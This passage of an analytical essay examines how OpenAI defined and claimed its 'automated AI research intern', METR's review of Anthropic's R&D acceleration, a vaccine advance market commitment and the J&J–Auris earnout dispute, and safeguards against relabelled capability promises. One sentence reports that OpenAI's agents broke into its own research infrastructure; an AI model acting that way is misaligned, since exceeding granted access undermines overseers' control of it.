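| 28 October 2025 | Pachocki, in the livestream | "meaningfully accelerate our researchers" | A significant amount of computing power |
| 28 October 2025 | Altman, in the livestream | Serve as "sort of an intern-level AI research assistant" | None |
| 29 October 2025 | Altman, in his post | Serve as an "automated AI research intern" | "hundreds of thousands of GPUs", the chips that run AI models |
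| 6 September 2026 | OpenAI, in its report | "carry out well-defined research tasks", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days | "under human direction" |

In 2025, Pachocki's version came closest to a test, and it concerned the system's effect on OpenAI's researchers, whereas the 2026 definition concerns the tasks the system can complete. A system could meet the 2026 definition without speeding up anyone's work, for example if it finishes a day's work in an hour but a researcher then spends a day checking it.

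"Well-defined" excludes much of what makes research difficult, such as deciding which question is worth asking and noticing that an experiment cannot answer it. "Under human direction" means a researcher can step in when the agent goes wrong. Both limits are reasonable for an intern, who normally works on assigned problems with a supervisor nearby, but OpenAI had not stated either one in the livestream or in Altman's post.

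The phrase "a few days" made the target more specific, and perhaps more demanding. In the livestream, Pachocki had measured progress by *time horizon*, the time people would need for the tasks a model can do, and put it at about five hours. Three eight-hour days would be nearly five times as long. In March 2026 he said on a podcast that OpenAI was extending its training beyond easily verified subjects and towards longer tasks, according to the profile published with the transcript. The September definition covers longer tasks, but only if they are well defined.

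### Agent hours, spending and experiments

OpenAI reported that by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent's running time, whether or not the work succeeds. If four agents each spend six hours on the same problem and three of them fail, their time still counts as three agent-workdays. The ratio was below one until June, so use had grown quickly.

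Some readers mistook the agents' running time for results. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, wrote that the agents produced more than three days of "research output" for each day that humans worked. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* interprets the number better, as a measure of how much work OpenAI hands to agents rather than how many researchers they could replace.

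The median researcher was using more than $600 of agent time a day by mid-August, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. In the first week of January the median had been zero, according to PyTorchKR's *OpenAI, 자동화 연구 인턴 목표 달성 발표와 함께 공개한 사내 측정치* (2026). OpenAI calculated these figures at the prices it charges outside developers, so they don't show what this use cost the company. It also counted everyone in the research organisation as a "researcher", including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

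The number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since OpenAI started tracking it in January 2025. This is a more direct measure of research than spending on computing, but OpenAI pointed out that it also had far more computing power than in 2025, which by itself lets people run more experiments.

A drop in researchers' requests for help from colleagues may be more persuasive evidence. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours where researchers could get help with broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped its sessions. Posts to one of the main internal help channels also fell, and OpenAI knew of no other human-run channel where the questions had moved. Agents seem to have taken over work that people used to do for one another, the sort an intern might do.

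### How OpenAI decided that a task had succeeded

OpenAI measured success with what it calls an "agentic classifier", an AI system that judged whether agents had done what researchers asked. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a human would probably have needed, and found that success rates generally rose between January and July in several groups. It counted only tasks for which it could find a true outcome, and left out any that the classifier marked as uncertain.

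Leaving out uncertain cases can change the result substantially. Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks, of which 40 clearly succeed, 30 clearly fail and 30 are uncertain. The published success rate would be 40 out of 70, or 57%. The true rate would be 40% if every uncertain task had failed and 70% if every one had succeeded. OpenAI's exclusions could therefore make the agents look either better or worse than they are.

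They probably also skew the sample towards tasks with clear outcomes. It is easy to tell whether an agent has fixed a crashed program, but it may take weeks before anyone can grade its answer about whether a new training method is promising. This skew suits a definition limited to "well-defined" tasks, but it makes the charts a weaker guide to research in general.

OpenAI was candid about how much help the agents needed. In the six months before the report, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. People still set priorities, chose which ideas to pursue and decided whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

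### "A few days" and the four-to-eight-hour tasks

The longest tasks for which OpenAI discusses results in the text of its report would take a human four to eight hours, at most one working day, but its definition includes tasks of "a few days". OpenAI says it met the goal "according to our measurements", so it may have unpublished results for longer tasks. It may also have relied on a handful of examples, which the definition would allow because the word "including" sets no minimum number of long tasks and no success rate.

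A follow-up report in November gave clearer numbers. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents working without intervention completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. That is rapid improvement, but a month after OpenAI declared the intern finished, its agents still failed about two thirds of the longer tasks when working without help.

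The gap could widen with longer tasks. If a three-day task were three one-day tasks in a row, each with a 35% chance of success, an agent would finish it without help only 4% of the time (0.35 × 0.35 × 0.35). This calculation is crude, because an agent that handles the first day well is probably suited to the rest of the task. The definition also does not require the agent to work alone, and the same agent might succeed quite often if a researcher corrected it each evening. It would then matter how much of the work the researcher did, since one intervention could be a five-second "yes" or an hour of debugging.

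EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that OpenAI had updated its method for the November comparison and warned that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents. Agents succeeded without help in 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but in only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. If researchers assigned equal numbers of each, the overall success rate would be 52%. If they assigned four monitoring tasks for every coding task, it would rise to about 68% even if the agents had not improved. The growth in October's success rates probably reflects both better agents and a change in the tasks they were assigned.

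### Whether OpenAI met its own goal

On an ordinary understanding of the word "intern", OpenAI has a good case that it met its target. The Information took Pachocki's 2025 forecast to mean AI that could do research "on the level of a research intern", and software that carries out assigned experiments, fixes the infrastructure and sometimes needs correcting fits that description fairly well. OpenAI also announced a result in the month it had named. There was no earlier, more precise test for it to fail, and it published figures that journalists could use against it, along with warnings about most of their weaknesses.

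A stricter reader could object that research interns often spend a whole summer on one project. Pachocki had also promised acceleration in 2025, but the September report says surprisingly little about it, and the part that most directly addresses that promise rests on staff impressions. OpenAI writes that its findings are consistent with the "broader impression many of us have internally" that agents are meaningfully accelerating research. It adds that overall progress will probably not keep pace with the measurements.

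Somewhat better evidence came in November. OpenAI asked 101 people what they would give up to keep the best agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. The choice was hypothetical, but people who found the agents useless would not have answered that way. In interviews, staff credited humans with the ideas behind Astra that they discussed, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce important insights for Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. They also criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop".

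Together, this evidence makes it likely that OpenAI had built something that deserved the name by autumn 2026, but the announcement itself is much weaker proof. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) observed that the company had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the grade. The reviewer thought the numbers were probably accurate, but that nobody outside the company could check them. It is also hard to name a result in the report that would have obliged OpenAI to say it had missed its goal. If agents had finished 20% of one-day tasks instead of 35%, they could still have been carrying out "well-defined research tasks under human direction".

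The answers to the four questions about changed promises are mixed here. OpenAI wrote the definition alone, published it together with the claim of success, and gained favourable publicity. But nobody had paid for the intern, and the new wording mainly supplied a missing test rather than replacing a settled one. The case is therefore milder than Tesla's change from "Automatic Driving" to "Autosteer", which came after customers had bought the product.

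### What an outside assessment adds

METR's work at Anthropic, the rival company that makes the Claude models, gives some idea of what an outside judge could contribute. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. Anthropic was less certain in its private report. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

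OpenAI wanted to report that it had reached a goal. Anthropic was judging itself against an early-warning threshold, which a company would generally prefer not to have crossed, so a company in its position is tempted to report that it hasn't. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold.

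*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks on its assessment, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on performance, computing power and staffing. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate. Even with good access, it did not produce a precise number. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models.

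The public also had to take much of the reasoning on trust. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers' work. METR could still publish its conclusions and list what was missing, which is considerably more than outsiders have for OpenAI's intern.

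The companies also measure different things. According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic calculated that the share of its research and development that Claude "led" rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude "led" a task if it did most of the work from a broad instruction while a human supervised. Claude itself provided some of the ratings behind this figure. Readers cannot tell from these numbers whether Anthropic had an "intern" in OpenAI's sense before or after OpenAI did.

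### The "automated AI researcher" due in March 2028

OpenAI's next target is an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028, and the company has already changed how it describes this goal. In October 2025 Pachocki described a system "capable of autonomously delivering on larger research projects" and a "fully automated" researcher. Altman called it "true" and "legitimate". In September 2026 OpenAI said it was aiming for an automated researcher "that can work under human supervision", and no longer used the words "true" and "legitimate".

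There is a good reason for the new phrase. OpenAI admits that it does not know how to safely reach full *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI builds better AI, which then does the same. In July its agents broke into its own research infrastructure. A company in that position ought to want supervision. The new phrase does not strictly contradict the old ones, since a person can supervise a system that does all the work itself. But it could also describe a system that needs correcting every day, which "fully automated" could not. Kahn, writing about the September announcement, still expected a system that could set its own research questions.

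TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* reports that Altman said in the livestream he would rather build the researcher "and define what that means" than satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI. This preference is sensible because research is narrower than all economically valuable work, but it only helps if the definition comes before the result. In *Research acceleration*, Willison (2026) called recursive self-improvement OpenAI's "new AGI", and without a fixed test the researcher could become as hard to define as AGI.

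OpenAI has about fifteen months left to settle one. The figures below are invented, but they show the kind of detail that would let someone else check the claim.

| What is still open | What OpenAI could fix now |
|---|---|
| What counts as a larger project | 40 unpublished research problems, each about three months' work for a skilled researcher, which outsiders choose after OpenAI has frozen the system |
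| Who chooses the approach | The system plans the experiments itself |
| How much people may help | They may stop the system for safety reasons, but not correct its plans or code |
| How often it must succeed | In at least 20 of the 40 projects, with uncertain outcomes counted as failures |
| What it may spend | A computing budget that OpenAI states in advance |
| When the result is due | 31 March 2028, with publication whether it passes or fails |

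Such a test would be expensive and might become outdated. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. Problems that look like three months' work today may take a researcher with good tools two weeks by 2028, so the test would also have to state whether the humans used for comparison can use AI.

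OpenAI already accepts outside checking in principle. In its June 2026 policy blueprint, according to PyTorchKR, OpenAI asked the US government to require independent audits and public tracking of recursive self-improvement, while allowing companies to redact trade secrets. Pachocki called in September for third-party auditors to help enforce safety frameworks. If OpenAI appointed an auditor for the March 2028 target, it would have to agree beforehand on what the auditor may publish. Publishing the list of problems, the success rate and the number of human interventions would let outsiders judge whether the system had done what OpenAI promised, while revealing little about how it works.

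## Two contracts outside AI that paid for a future result: a vaccine commitment and a surgical robot

OpenAI can still write a test for its automated researcher before the system exists. Two well-documented medical contracts similarly set conditions for payment in advance, and both used an outside judge. In 2007, donors promised to buy a vaccine for poor countries, and an independent committee decided which products qualified. In 2019, Johnson & Johnson (J&J) bought a maker of surgical robots and agreed to pay up to $2.35bn more if the robots reached certain milestones, most of which depended on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The donors got their vaccine, but J&J never submitted the main robot for approval, and the sellers spent more than five years in court.

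### How the vaccine commitment worked

Pneumococcus is a bacterium that causes pneumonia and other infections. In 2007 the World Health Organization (WHO) estimated that it killed more than 700,000 children under five in developing countries each year. A vaccine had been on sale since 2000, but it was too expensive for those countries and was designed for the strains common in rich ones.

Manufacturers had little reason to build factories for customers who could pay so little. They also faced what economists call a *hold-up problem*. Once a company has paid for research and a factory, buyers can push the price down towards the cost of making one more dose, because the company cannot recover its investment by refusing to sell. A company that expects this builds too little capacity or none at all.

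An *advance market commitment* sets the price before the company invests. Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster proposed the idea in 2004 for diseases such as malaria. Five countries and the Gates Foundation then pledged $1.5bn to try it on pneumococcus, as Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020) recount in *Advance Market Commitments*. Gavi, an international alliance that funds vaccines for low-income countries, ran the scheme. Gavi's *How it works* describes the main steps:

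1. **Profile.** Experts wrote down the minimum that a vaccine had to achieve. WHO's *Target Product Profile (TPP) for the Advance Market Commitment* required it to cover strains behind at least 60% of invasive cases in the target region, including strains 1, 5 and 14. It had to need no more than three doses in a baby's first year, keep for 24 months in a refrigerator, and be about as safe as the vaccine already on sale.
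2. **Eligibility.** An independent committee decided whether each vaccine met the profile.
3. **Supply contract.** A manufacturer with an eligible vaccine promised UNICEF, which buys for Gavi, a number of doses a year for ten years, at no more than $3.50 each.
4. **Subsidy.** The manufacturer received an extra $3.50 on roughly the first fifth of those doses, so it earned up to $7.00 a dose at the start.
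5. **Long-run price.** After the subsidy ran out, the manufacturer still had to supply the remaining doses at $3.50 or less.

In 2010 GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year. That was 15% of the projected need of 200 million, so each company qualified for 15% of the fund, or $225m. At $3.50 a dose, the subsidy covered about 64 million of the 300 million doses each would deliver over ten years. The average price over the whole contract was therefore at most $4.25 a dose.

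The subsidy depended on how much a company promised to supply because, with a simple bonus on every dose, a sole supplier could have kept a small factory and still collected the whole fund eventually. A bigger factory would only have brought the money in sooner.

### Faster vaccination, but little new research

Annual supply to the eligible countries rose from 3 million doses in 2010 to 150 million in 2017, according to Gavi's final evaluation, *Mécanisme pilote de garantie de marché du vaccin conjugué contre le pneumocoque* (2021). By 2018, nearly half of the children in those countries were getting the full course, a higher rate than in the rest of the world.

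Kremer and colleagues compared the pneumococcal vaccine with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi supported over a similar period without an advance commitment. Pneumococcal coverage in Gavi's countries caught up with the global rate almost five years sooner than rotavirus coverage did. They calculated that 67 million fewer babies would have received the pneumococcal vaccine if it had spread as slowly as the rotavirus vaccine. Boston Consulting Group's *The Advance Market Commitment Pilot for Pneumococcal Vaccines* (2015) found that 53 countries introduced the pneumococcal vaccine in its first six years, compared with 19 for the rotavirus vaccine.

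The commitment probably deserves only part of the credit. Kremer, Levin and Snyder, who helped design it, acknowledge that nobody knows what would have happened without it. By March 2015, Gavi had also spent $1.184bn of other money on the same vaccine, more than the $851m from the donors' fund. According to the final evaluation, demand might have been high anyway because the disease killed so many children.

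The effect on research was much weaker. When the donors' advisers chose pneumococcus in 2006, two suitable vaccines were already in advanced development, and both came out about when their makers had expected. The designers had hoped that a third company would bring the price down, but the Serum Institute of India's vaccine reached the market only in 2020, five years late. In its *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment* (2020), the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) called the choice of disease a flaw from the outset, because poor countries needed an affordable vaccine rather than a newly invented one.

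The economists reply that a commitment for a nearly finished product is mainly meant to get factories built. This is a fair defence of the design, but the scheme's first official objective was to "accelerate" the development of vaccines. The donors had defined success for the programme much less carefully than they had defined the vaccine. The final evaluation noted that nobody had specified whether "accelerate" meant finishing existing projects sooner, encouraging new ones, or both.

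### Whether the price was too high

GSK and Pfizer received 82% of the $1.5bn. MSF argued that the designers had set the $3.50 price without enough information about the companies' costs, and that a lower price might have been enough. The Serum Institute later agreed to supply its vaccine at $2.00 a dose (Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Pneumonia vaccine price drops dramatically for lower income countries* (2020)). This gives MSF's complaint some support, though the Serum Institute's vaccine was somewhat cheaper to make.

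Kremer and colleagues replied that offering too little would have been a far worse mistake than offering too much. They estimated that each dose saved 0.063 years of healthy life. Paying $2.00 instead of $3.50 would have freed $1.50 a dose for other health programmes. If those programmes needed $1,638 to save one healthy year, the $1.50 would have saved only about 0.0009 years. The lower price would have been worth the risk only if the chance that manufacturers would refuse it was below 1.5%. If other programmes could save a healthy year for $150, that limit would rise to about 25%.

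The calculation justifies some overpayment when the buyer does not know the seller's costs, but part of MSF's complaint was that the designers should have found out more about those costs. The economists also conceded that at least one company would probably have accepted less, since both kept supplying the vaccine after the price fell to $2.90.

For children, the shortages were a more serious failure. MSF estimated that they reached up to 29 million doses between 2012 and 2014, and that 26 million children were born without access to the vaccine as a result. According to Boston Consulting Group, UNICEF had deliberately reserved part of the fund for a third manufacturer, so GSK and Pfizer expanded less than they might have.

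### Why the definition of the vaccine held

MSF criticised the choice of disease, the price and the supply, but did not dispute that the vaccines met the profile. A laboratory can identify the strains in a vaccine and check whether it survives two years in a refrigerator. The manufacturers did not judge their own products, and the donors could not raise their requirements after the factories were built.

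The manufacturers also earned nothing by announcing success. They received money for each dose they delivered, whereas Tesla collected the full price of FSD years before it was due. Countries paid a small share too, initially $0.20 a dose in the scheme's standard case. Kremer and colleagues call such payments a "market test", because a country can decline a product that nobody wants even if it meets every written requirement. The test matters most for products that are still far from being invented. A malaria vaccine could meet its profile and still be useless if scientists had meanwhile wiped out the mosquitoes that carry the disease.

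The profile was also easier to write because two vaccines were nearly finished, so its writers knew roughly what they would be buying. This creates a different risk, that companies will lobby for specifications that suit their own product and exclude a rival's. Because this lobbying happens before anyone signs the contract, even a strict judge can't correct its effects afterwards.

### The ten milestones in the Auris deal

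When two companies disagree about what an unfinished product is worth, the buyer can pay part of the price at once and the rest only if the product reaches agreed milestones. Lawyers call the later payment an *earnout*. Earnouts are common in the life sciences, according to Sidley's *Delaware Supreme Court Makes Earnouts Less Risky for Buyers* (2026). But after the sale, the buyer usually controls the work needed to reach the milestones.

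Auris Health sold a robot called Monarch, which doctors used to examine the lungs, and was developing another, iPlatform, for abdominal surgery. Johnson & Johnson bought the company for $3.4bn in 2019. The Delaware Supreme Court's *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC* (2026) lists the ten milestones that would entitle Auris's former shareholders to more money.

| Milestone | Payment | Deadline |
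|---|---|---|
| iPlatform: clearance for one upper and one lower abdominal operation | $400m | End of 2021 |
| iPlatform: clearance for four wider groups of operations | $150m each | End of 2023 |
| Either robot: clearance for a procedure inside the digestive tract | $150m | End of 2023 |
| Monarch: clearance for procedures in the urinary system | $100m | End of 2020 |
| Monarch: clearance for destroying diseased soft tissue | $100m | End of 2022 |
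| Total robot sales of $575m | $500m | End of 2022 |
| Total robot sales of $1.65bn | $500m | End of 2024 |

Each of the eight regulatory milestones required a 510(k) clearance, which the FDA gives to a device that is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. These were excellent success criteria because the contract specified the procedures, the type of clearance, the sum and the date, and the FDA had no stake in what J&J paid.

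Auris's leaders worried about what would happen before a robot reached the FDA, especially since J&J was developing a competing robot, Verb. They therefore insisted that the contract require J&J to put as much effort into the regulatory milestones as it usually put into its own "priority" devices of similar potential. J&J could consider ten factors, including safety, the difficulty of approval and expected profit, but it could not act in order to avoid the milestone payments or let their cost influence its decisions.

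### How J&J missed the milestones

Within days of completing the purchase, J&J tested iPlatform against Verb in an internal contest called Project Manhattan. Eight surgeons tried seven demanding operations on both machines over 25 days. Auris took more than 80 people off their planned work to prepare an early prototype for operations much harder than those in the first milestone.

iPlatform won, but J&J then merged the two projects and moved more than 200 Verb employees onto the team. Within a year, every engineer from iPlatform's original clinical engineering team had left. J&J's own documents predicted that the merger would delay the robot. When the chief executive, Alex Gorsky, asked why the combined robot had a lower valuation than the two separate ones, the chief financial officer pointed out that the figures still assumed J&J would make all the milestone payments. The combined plan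 looked better if it did not have to. J&J also insisted on starting with a complex stomach operation, although Auris had negotiated a first milestone that simpler surgery could meet.

In August 2019, the FDA told the companies that new surgical robots like iPlatform could no longer use the 510(k) route for their first clearance. It later confirmed that iPlatform could use De Novo, a route for devices with no equivalent on the market. J&J's analysts expected the change to add only about sixty days, and Auris had left five months to spare before the first deadline.

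J&J nevertheless treated the change as the end of the milestones. In April 2020 it announced that it had reduced their value in its accounts to zero, which produced a first-quarter gain of about $983.6m. It told Auris employees that the milestones had been "canceled" and replaced their bonuses with a single bonus tied to a later date. By the end of 2021 it had abandoned iPlatform without submitting it to the FDA, and it paid none of the $2.35bn.

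J&J did not contest most of these findings on appeal, so the case is unusually good evidence of what a payer can do when it controls the work. The FDA never had an application to judge, so J&J did not need to persuade it to refuse clearance.

### The judgment and the appeal

In September 2024 Vice Chancellor Lori Will, of Delaware's Court of Chancery, awarded the former shareholders just over $1.011bn including interest. The largest part was $900m for six missed iPlatform milestones, including the one that either robot could meet. Will multiplied each payment by the chance of success that the two companies had estimated before the sale:

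- First milestone: $400m × 75% = $300m
- Five later milestones: $750m × 80% = $600m

She added about $61m for fraud. In January 2019 Gorsky told Auris the $100m tissue milestone was so certain that it was effectively an up-front payment. J&J's deal team had learned ten days earlier that a patient in a related study had died and that the FDA was investigating.

On 12 January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the $300m award for the first milestone and upheld the rest. Will had reasoned that the companies would have agreed to count De Novo approval if they had thought of it. The Supreme Court held that they could have anticipated it, because the De Novo route already existed when they signed and the FDA had warned Auris in October 2018 that 510(k) might be unavailable. The contract named only 510(k), so a different approval could not trigger the payment, even if the change of route made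 almost no practical difference to the robot.

The court relied partly on an older case about a contract that barred a partner from competing in "Cellular Service". Regulators later created a new kind of mobile licence, and the court in that case refused to extend the ban to it. The parties had chosen a category that existed when they made the contract, and they were bound by that choice.

The five later milestones survived because iPlatform, once it had De Novo approval, could have served as its own equivalent device for later 510(k) clearances. J&J therefore had to pursue De Novo approval for those milestones, even though it would not have earned the sellers the first $400m. J&J also argued that the ten factors let it put profit ahead of the milestones. The judges disagreed, because that reading would have made the promise of "priority" treatment meaningless.

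The final judgment was about $811m, according to Selendy Gay (2026), the law firm that represented the sellers. That figure includes interest and is roughly a third of the maximum earnout. The sellers recovered nothing under the contract for the two milestones that only Monarch could meet, because Will found J&J's efforts on them flawed but reasonable.

The damages formula was fair to the sellers but is a rather weak deterrent. For the five later milestones, J&J owed $600m, the amount it would have expected to pay if it had tried honestly to reach them. A buyer that thinks it might escape a lawsuit could therefore expect to pay less by not trying. Interest, legal costs and the profits from a successful robot give the buyer other reasons to try.

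### How far the two contracts transfer to AI

The vaccine commitment works best as a model for narrow promises about AI. For example, a city could offer to pay for robotaxi trips in a named area, in ordinary weather, with no employee in the car and a stated limit on remote help. An independent committee could check that those conditions were met, and the city would pay only for completed trips.

General AI capability is much harder to define in a profile. A refrigerator test meant the same thing in 2020 as in 2010, but a developer can train a model on the kind of problem in a published test, and the work that counts as economically valuable changes as machines take it over. The expert panel that Microsoft and OpenAI agreed on in 2025 resembled the vaccine committee in form, but the companies published no profile for it to apply.

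A commitment that pays on delivery also leaves the company to finance development, and companies often presell to raise that money. GSK and Pfizer could afford their factories. The Serum Institute received grants in addition to the commitment and was still five years late. *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2022) found that the best design depends heavily on how far along the product is. An AI capability that nobody knows how to build is closer to the malaria vaccine of the original proposal than to the nearly finished pneumococcal vaccines of the pilot, so the pilot's success is weak evidence that such a commitment would work for that capability.

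The Auris case applies to AI more directly than the vaccine commitment does, because its conflict of interest doesn't depend on medicine. Suppose a large technology company buys an AI start-up and owes its founders $500m if their model passes an agreed test within three years. The buyer now controls the computing power the model needs, and could give it to its own model instead without changing the test. A duty to treat the two models equally would help, but the founders might need years of litigation to enforce it. Even though the Auris sellers could point to a comparable J&J robot, the two sides produced more than 1.5 million documents.

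A contract that names an outside standard can also fail when the standard changes. If it promises "Level 4" driving, a new edition of the SAE standard may move the boundary, as the 2021 edition did for cars that rely on remote drivers. A named benchmark may become too easy or disappear. In an alert quoted in *Earnout Lessons from Del. Supreme Court Decision in J&J v. Fortis Advisors* (2026), lawyers advise companies to consider that a regulator might remove or replace the approval they name, even if this seems unlikely. AI companies would find it hard to convince a judge that they could not have foreseen a benchmark going out of date.

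Damages would be harder to calculate too. Will could use the companies' own estimates of the chance of FDA approval, which were 75% and 80%. Microsoft's and OpenAI's chief executives disagreed in 2025 about whether AGI was near, so a judge estimating its probability would have had no comparable figure to start from.

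## Which safeguards keep a promised capability from being redefined

For the hypothetical company with 100,000 prepaid buyers, relabelling its existing version was the cheapest choice. It cost $470m, compared with $800m for refunds and $1.2bn for finishing the work. A safeguard helps if it makes relabelling more expensive, makes finishing cheaper, or withholds the buyers' money from the company until the capability exists.

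### A written test with its version and conditions

A test that both sides can read at the time of sale leaves a court less to interpret, so it raises the chance of a penalty above the 30% that the company's lawyers assumed. If that chance exceeds two thirds, refunding becomes cheaper.

A contract that defines a capability by a benchmark score also has to fix the set of tasks, the setup and the computing budget. When OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September 2026, journalists reported a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar problems. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published the same day by ARC Prize, which runs the test, gives the model 62.7% on a "semi-private" set of tasks, at a cost of $26,000, with a standard setup that lets it carry notes forward. Both figures may be accurate, because the setup affects the score. If a contract required only "90% on ARC-AGI-3", the seller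 could cite the first score and the buyer the second.

A test of a promised capability should limit the number of attempts. Suppose a driving feature passes if it completes 200 trips in a row without human help. A system that fails on one trip in 100 has about a 13% chance of passing. If the maker can try ten times and report the best run, the chance rises to about 76%.

A written test does little to protect buyers if the seller writes an easy one, and few customers read a technical annex before buying a car. A precise test can also hurt the party it was meant to protect, as it did the sellers of Auris when the FDA stopped accepting the only approval route named in their first milestone.

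### A judge with access and a fixed fee

If the company runs the test itself, it can still count a doubtful trip as a success. An outside judge makes that decision instead, so relabelling an inadequate version as the promised capability works only if the judge accepts it.

How the judge is paid matters a great deal. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues tested this on pollution audits in Gujarat, India, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck part of their work. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. The researchers made these changes together, so the fee alone may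 not explain the results, but an AI company could copy the whole arrangement.

Access is harder to arrange, and even METR had to leave much of its evidence on Anthropic unpublished. A judge who sees only a demonstration can't tell whether staff were helping behind the scenes, so the contract has to give the judge access to the logs as well as the product. A $2m assessment would cost $20 for each of the 100,000 buyers, which is a small part of an $8,000 price but a large part of what a phone buyer pays for one feature. The judge also needs a test to apply. Microsoft and OpenAI agreed on an expert panel, but nobody published a test for it to apply.

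### Escrow and automatic refunds

With escrow, a third party holds the buyers' money and pays the seller only when the judge accepts the capability. This changes the company's choice more than any other safeguard does. If the company relabels and the judge refuses, the $800m goes back to the buyers and the company still loses $200m in reputation. Relabelling then costs the company $1bn, while an honest refund costs it $800m.

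The company might hope to fool the judge. If it succeeds with probability *p*, relabelling costs (1 − *p*) × $800m + $200m on average, which is less than $800m only when *p* is above 25%. Any later penalty, which this calculation excludes, would make relabelling even less attractive. Escrow also ensures that the money for a refund still exists.

But the company cannot spend that money on development. Florida has a compromise for flats sold before the building is finished. The developer must keep deposits of up to 10% of the price in escrow, but may spend anything above that on construction if the contract allows it. A software company could keep a larger share in escrow. If it put in half of each $8,000, it would have $400m for engineers, and every buyer would be sure of getting at least $4,000 back.

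With an automatic refund, the seller repays the buyer on a set date unless the capability has passed. Unlike Apple's customers, the buyer doesn't have to file a claim. This is a weaker safeguard than having a third party hold the money, because it depends on the seller still having it, but it doesn't require a third party.

American shoppers already have a version of this right for goods they order online or by post. Under a rule of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, a seller who can't ship on time must let the customer choose between waiting and a refund. If the delay is long or has no end date, the seller generally has to cancel the order and refund the customer unless the customer agrees to wait. The FTC wrote the rule for goods that have not shipped, so it fits poorly when a car arrives without a software feature. But the principle would transfer fairly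 easily, and it would have required Tesla to ask its 2016 buyers periodically whether they still wanted to wait.

None of the companies in the Tesla, Apple and robotaxi cases held customers' money in escrow, so there is no direct evidence of how it would work for an AI feature. A refund deadline can also pressure the seller to compromise on safety, because $800m would depend on the product passing by that date. For a product that could injure people, the contract should let the seller offer an extension, with a refund for anyone who declines. The refund should include interest, because otherwise the buyer has given the company an interest-free loan. At 4% a year, $8,000 grows to about $9,730 in five years.

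### Paying only for present functions

A seller that charges only for what the product does today, as Tesla now does for FSD, has no prepayment to refund. Someone who cancels after a year at $99 a month has paid $1,188 and received a year of supervised driving. Many people seem willing to pay for the present product, since Tesla's number of subscribers is growing.

This protects the subscription payments but not the rest of the purchase. A carmaker could charge monthly for supervised driving while telling buyers that the car will one day drive itself. The price of the car could then include that promise, as the price of the iPhone may have included promises about Siri.

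Development still needs money, and more of it has to come from investors, so promises about the future are then made to them. Investors may care about how the work is done, which customers never see. If a person rather than software fills in the form when a shopper orders trainers through an app, the shopper still gets the same trainers, but an investor who has paid for automation gets a very different business.

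### Evidence before the advertisement runs

In the United States, advertisers must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they make it. The FTC has enforced this principle for decades. It applies earlier than the other safeguards, because if the company cannot support the claim, it should not use the claim to collect the $800m.

In 2024, the FTC applied the rule to DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The agency alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. The order, finalised in February 2025, required DoNotPay to pay $193,000, notify past subscribers and stop making such claims without evidence.

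The rule works best for claims about what a product does now. For a prediction, a reasonable basis might be test results and a credible engineering plan. Musk's 2021 forecasts would have looked weak by that standard, since Tesla's own director of Autopilot software had contradicted them when speaking to officials. But a seller can usually find an engineer who will support an optimistic forecast, and a regulator has to notice the claim before it can ask for the evidence. California's newer law on naming driver-assistance features avoids some of that difficulty by restricting the names companies can use.

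### False claims that a machine did the work

Albert Saniger founded Nate, a shopping app, around 2018. A user who found a product on a shop's website could tap once, and Nate would choose the size, enter the payment details and place the order. Saniger marketed the app as working "like magic", according to Holland & Knight (2025), and told investors that AI did the work.

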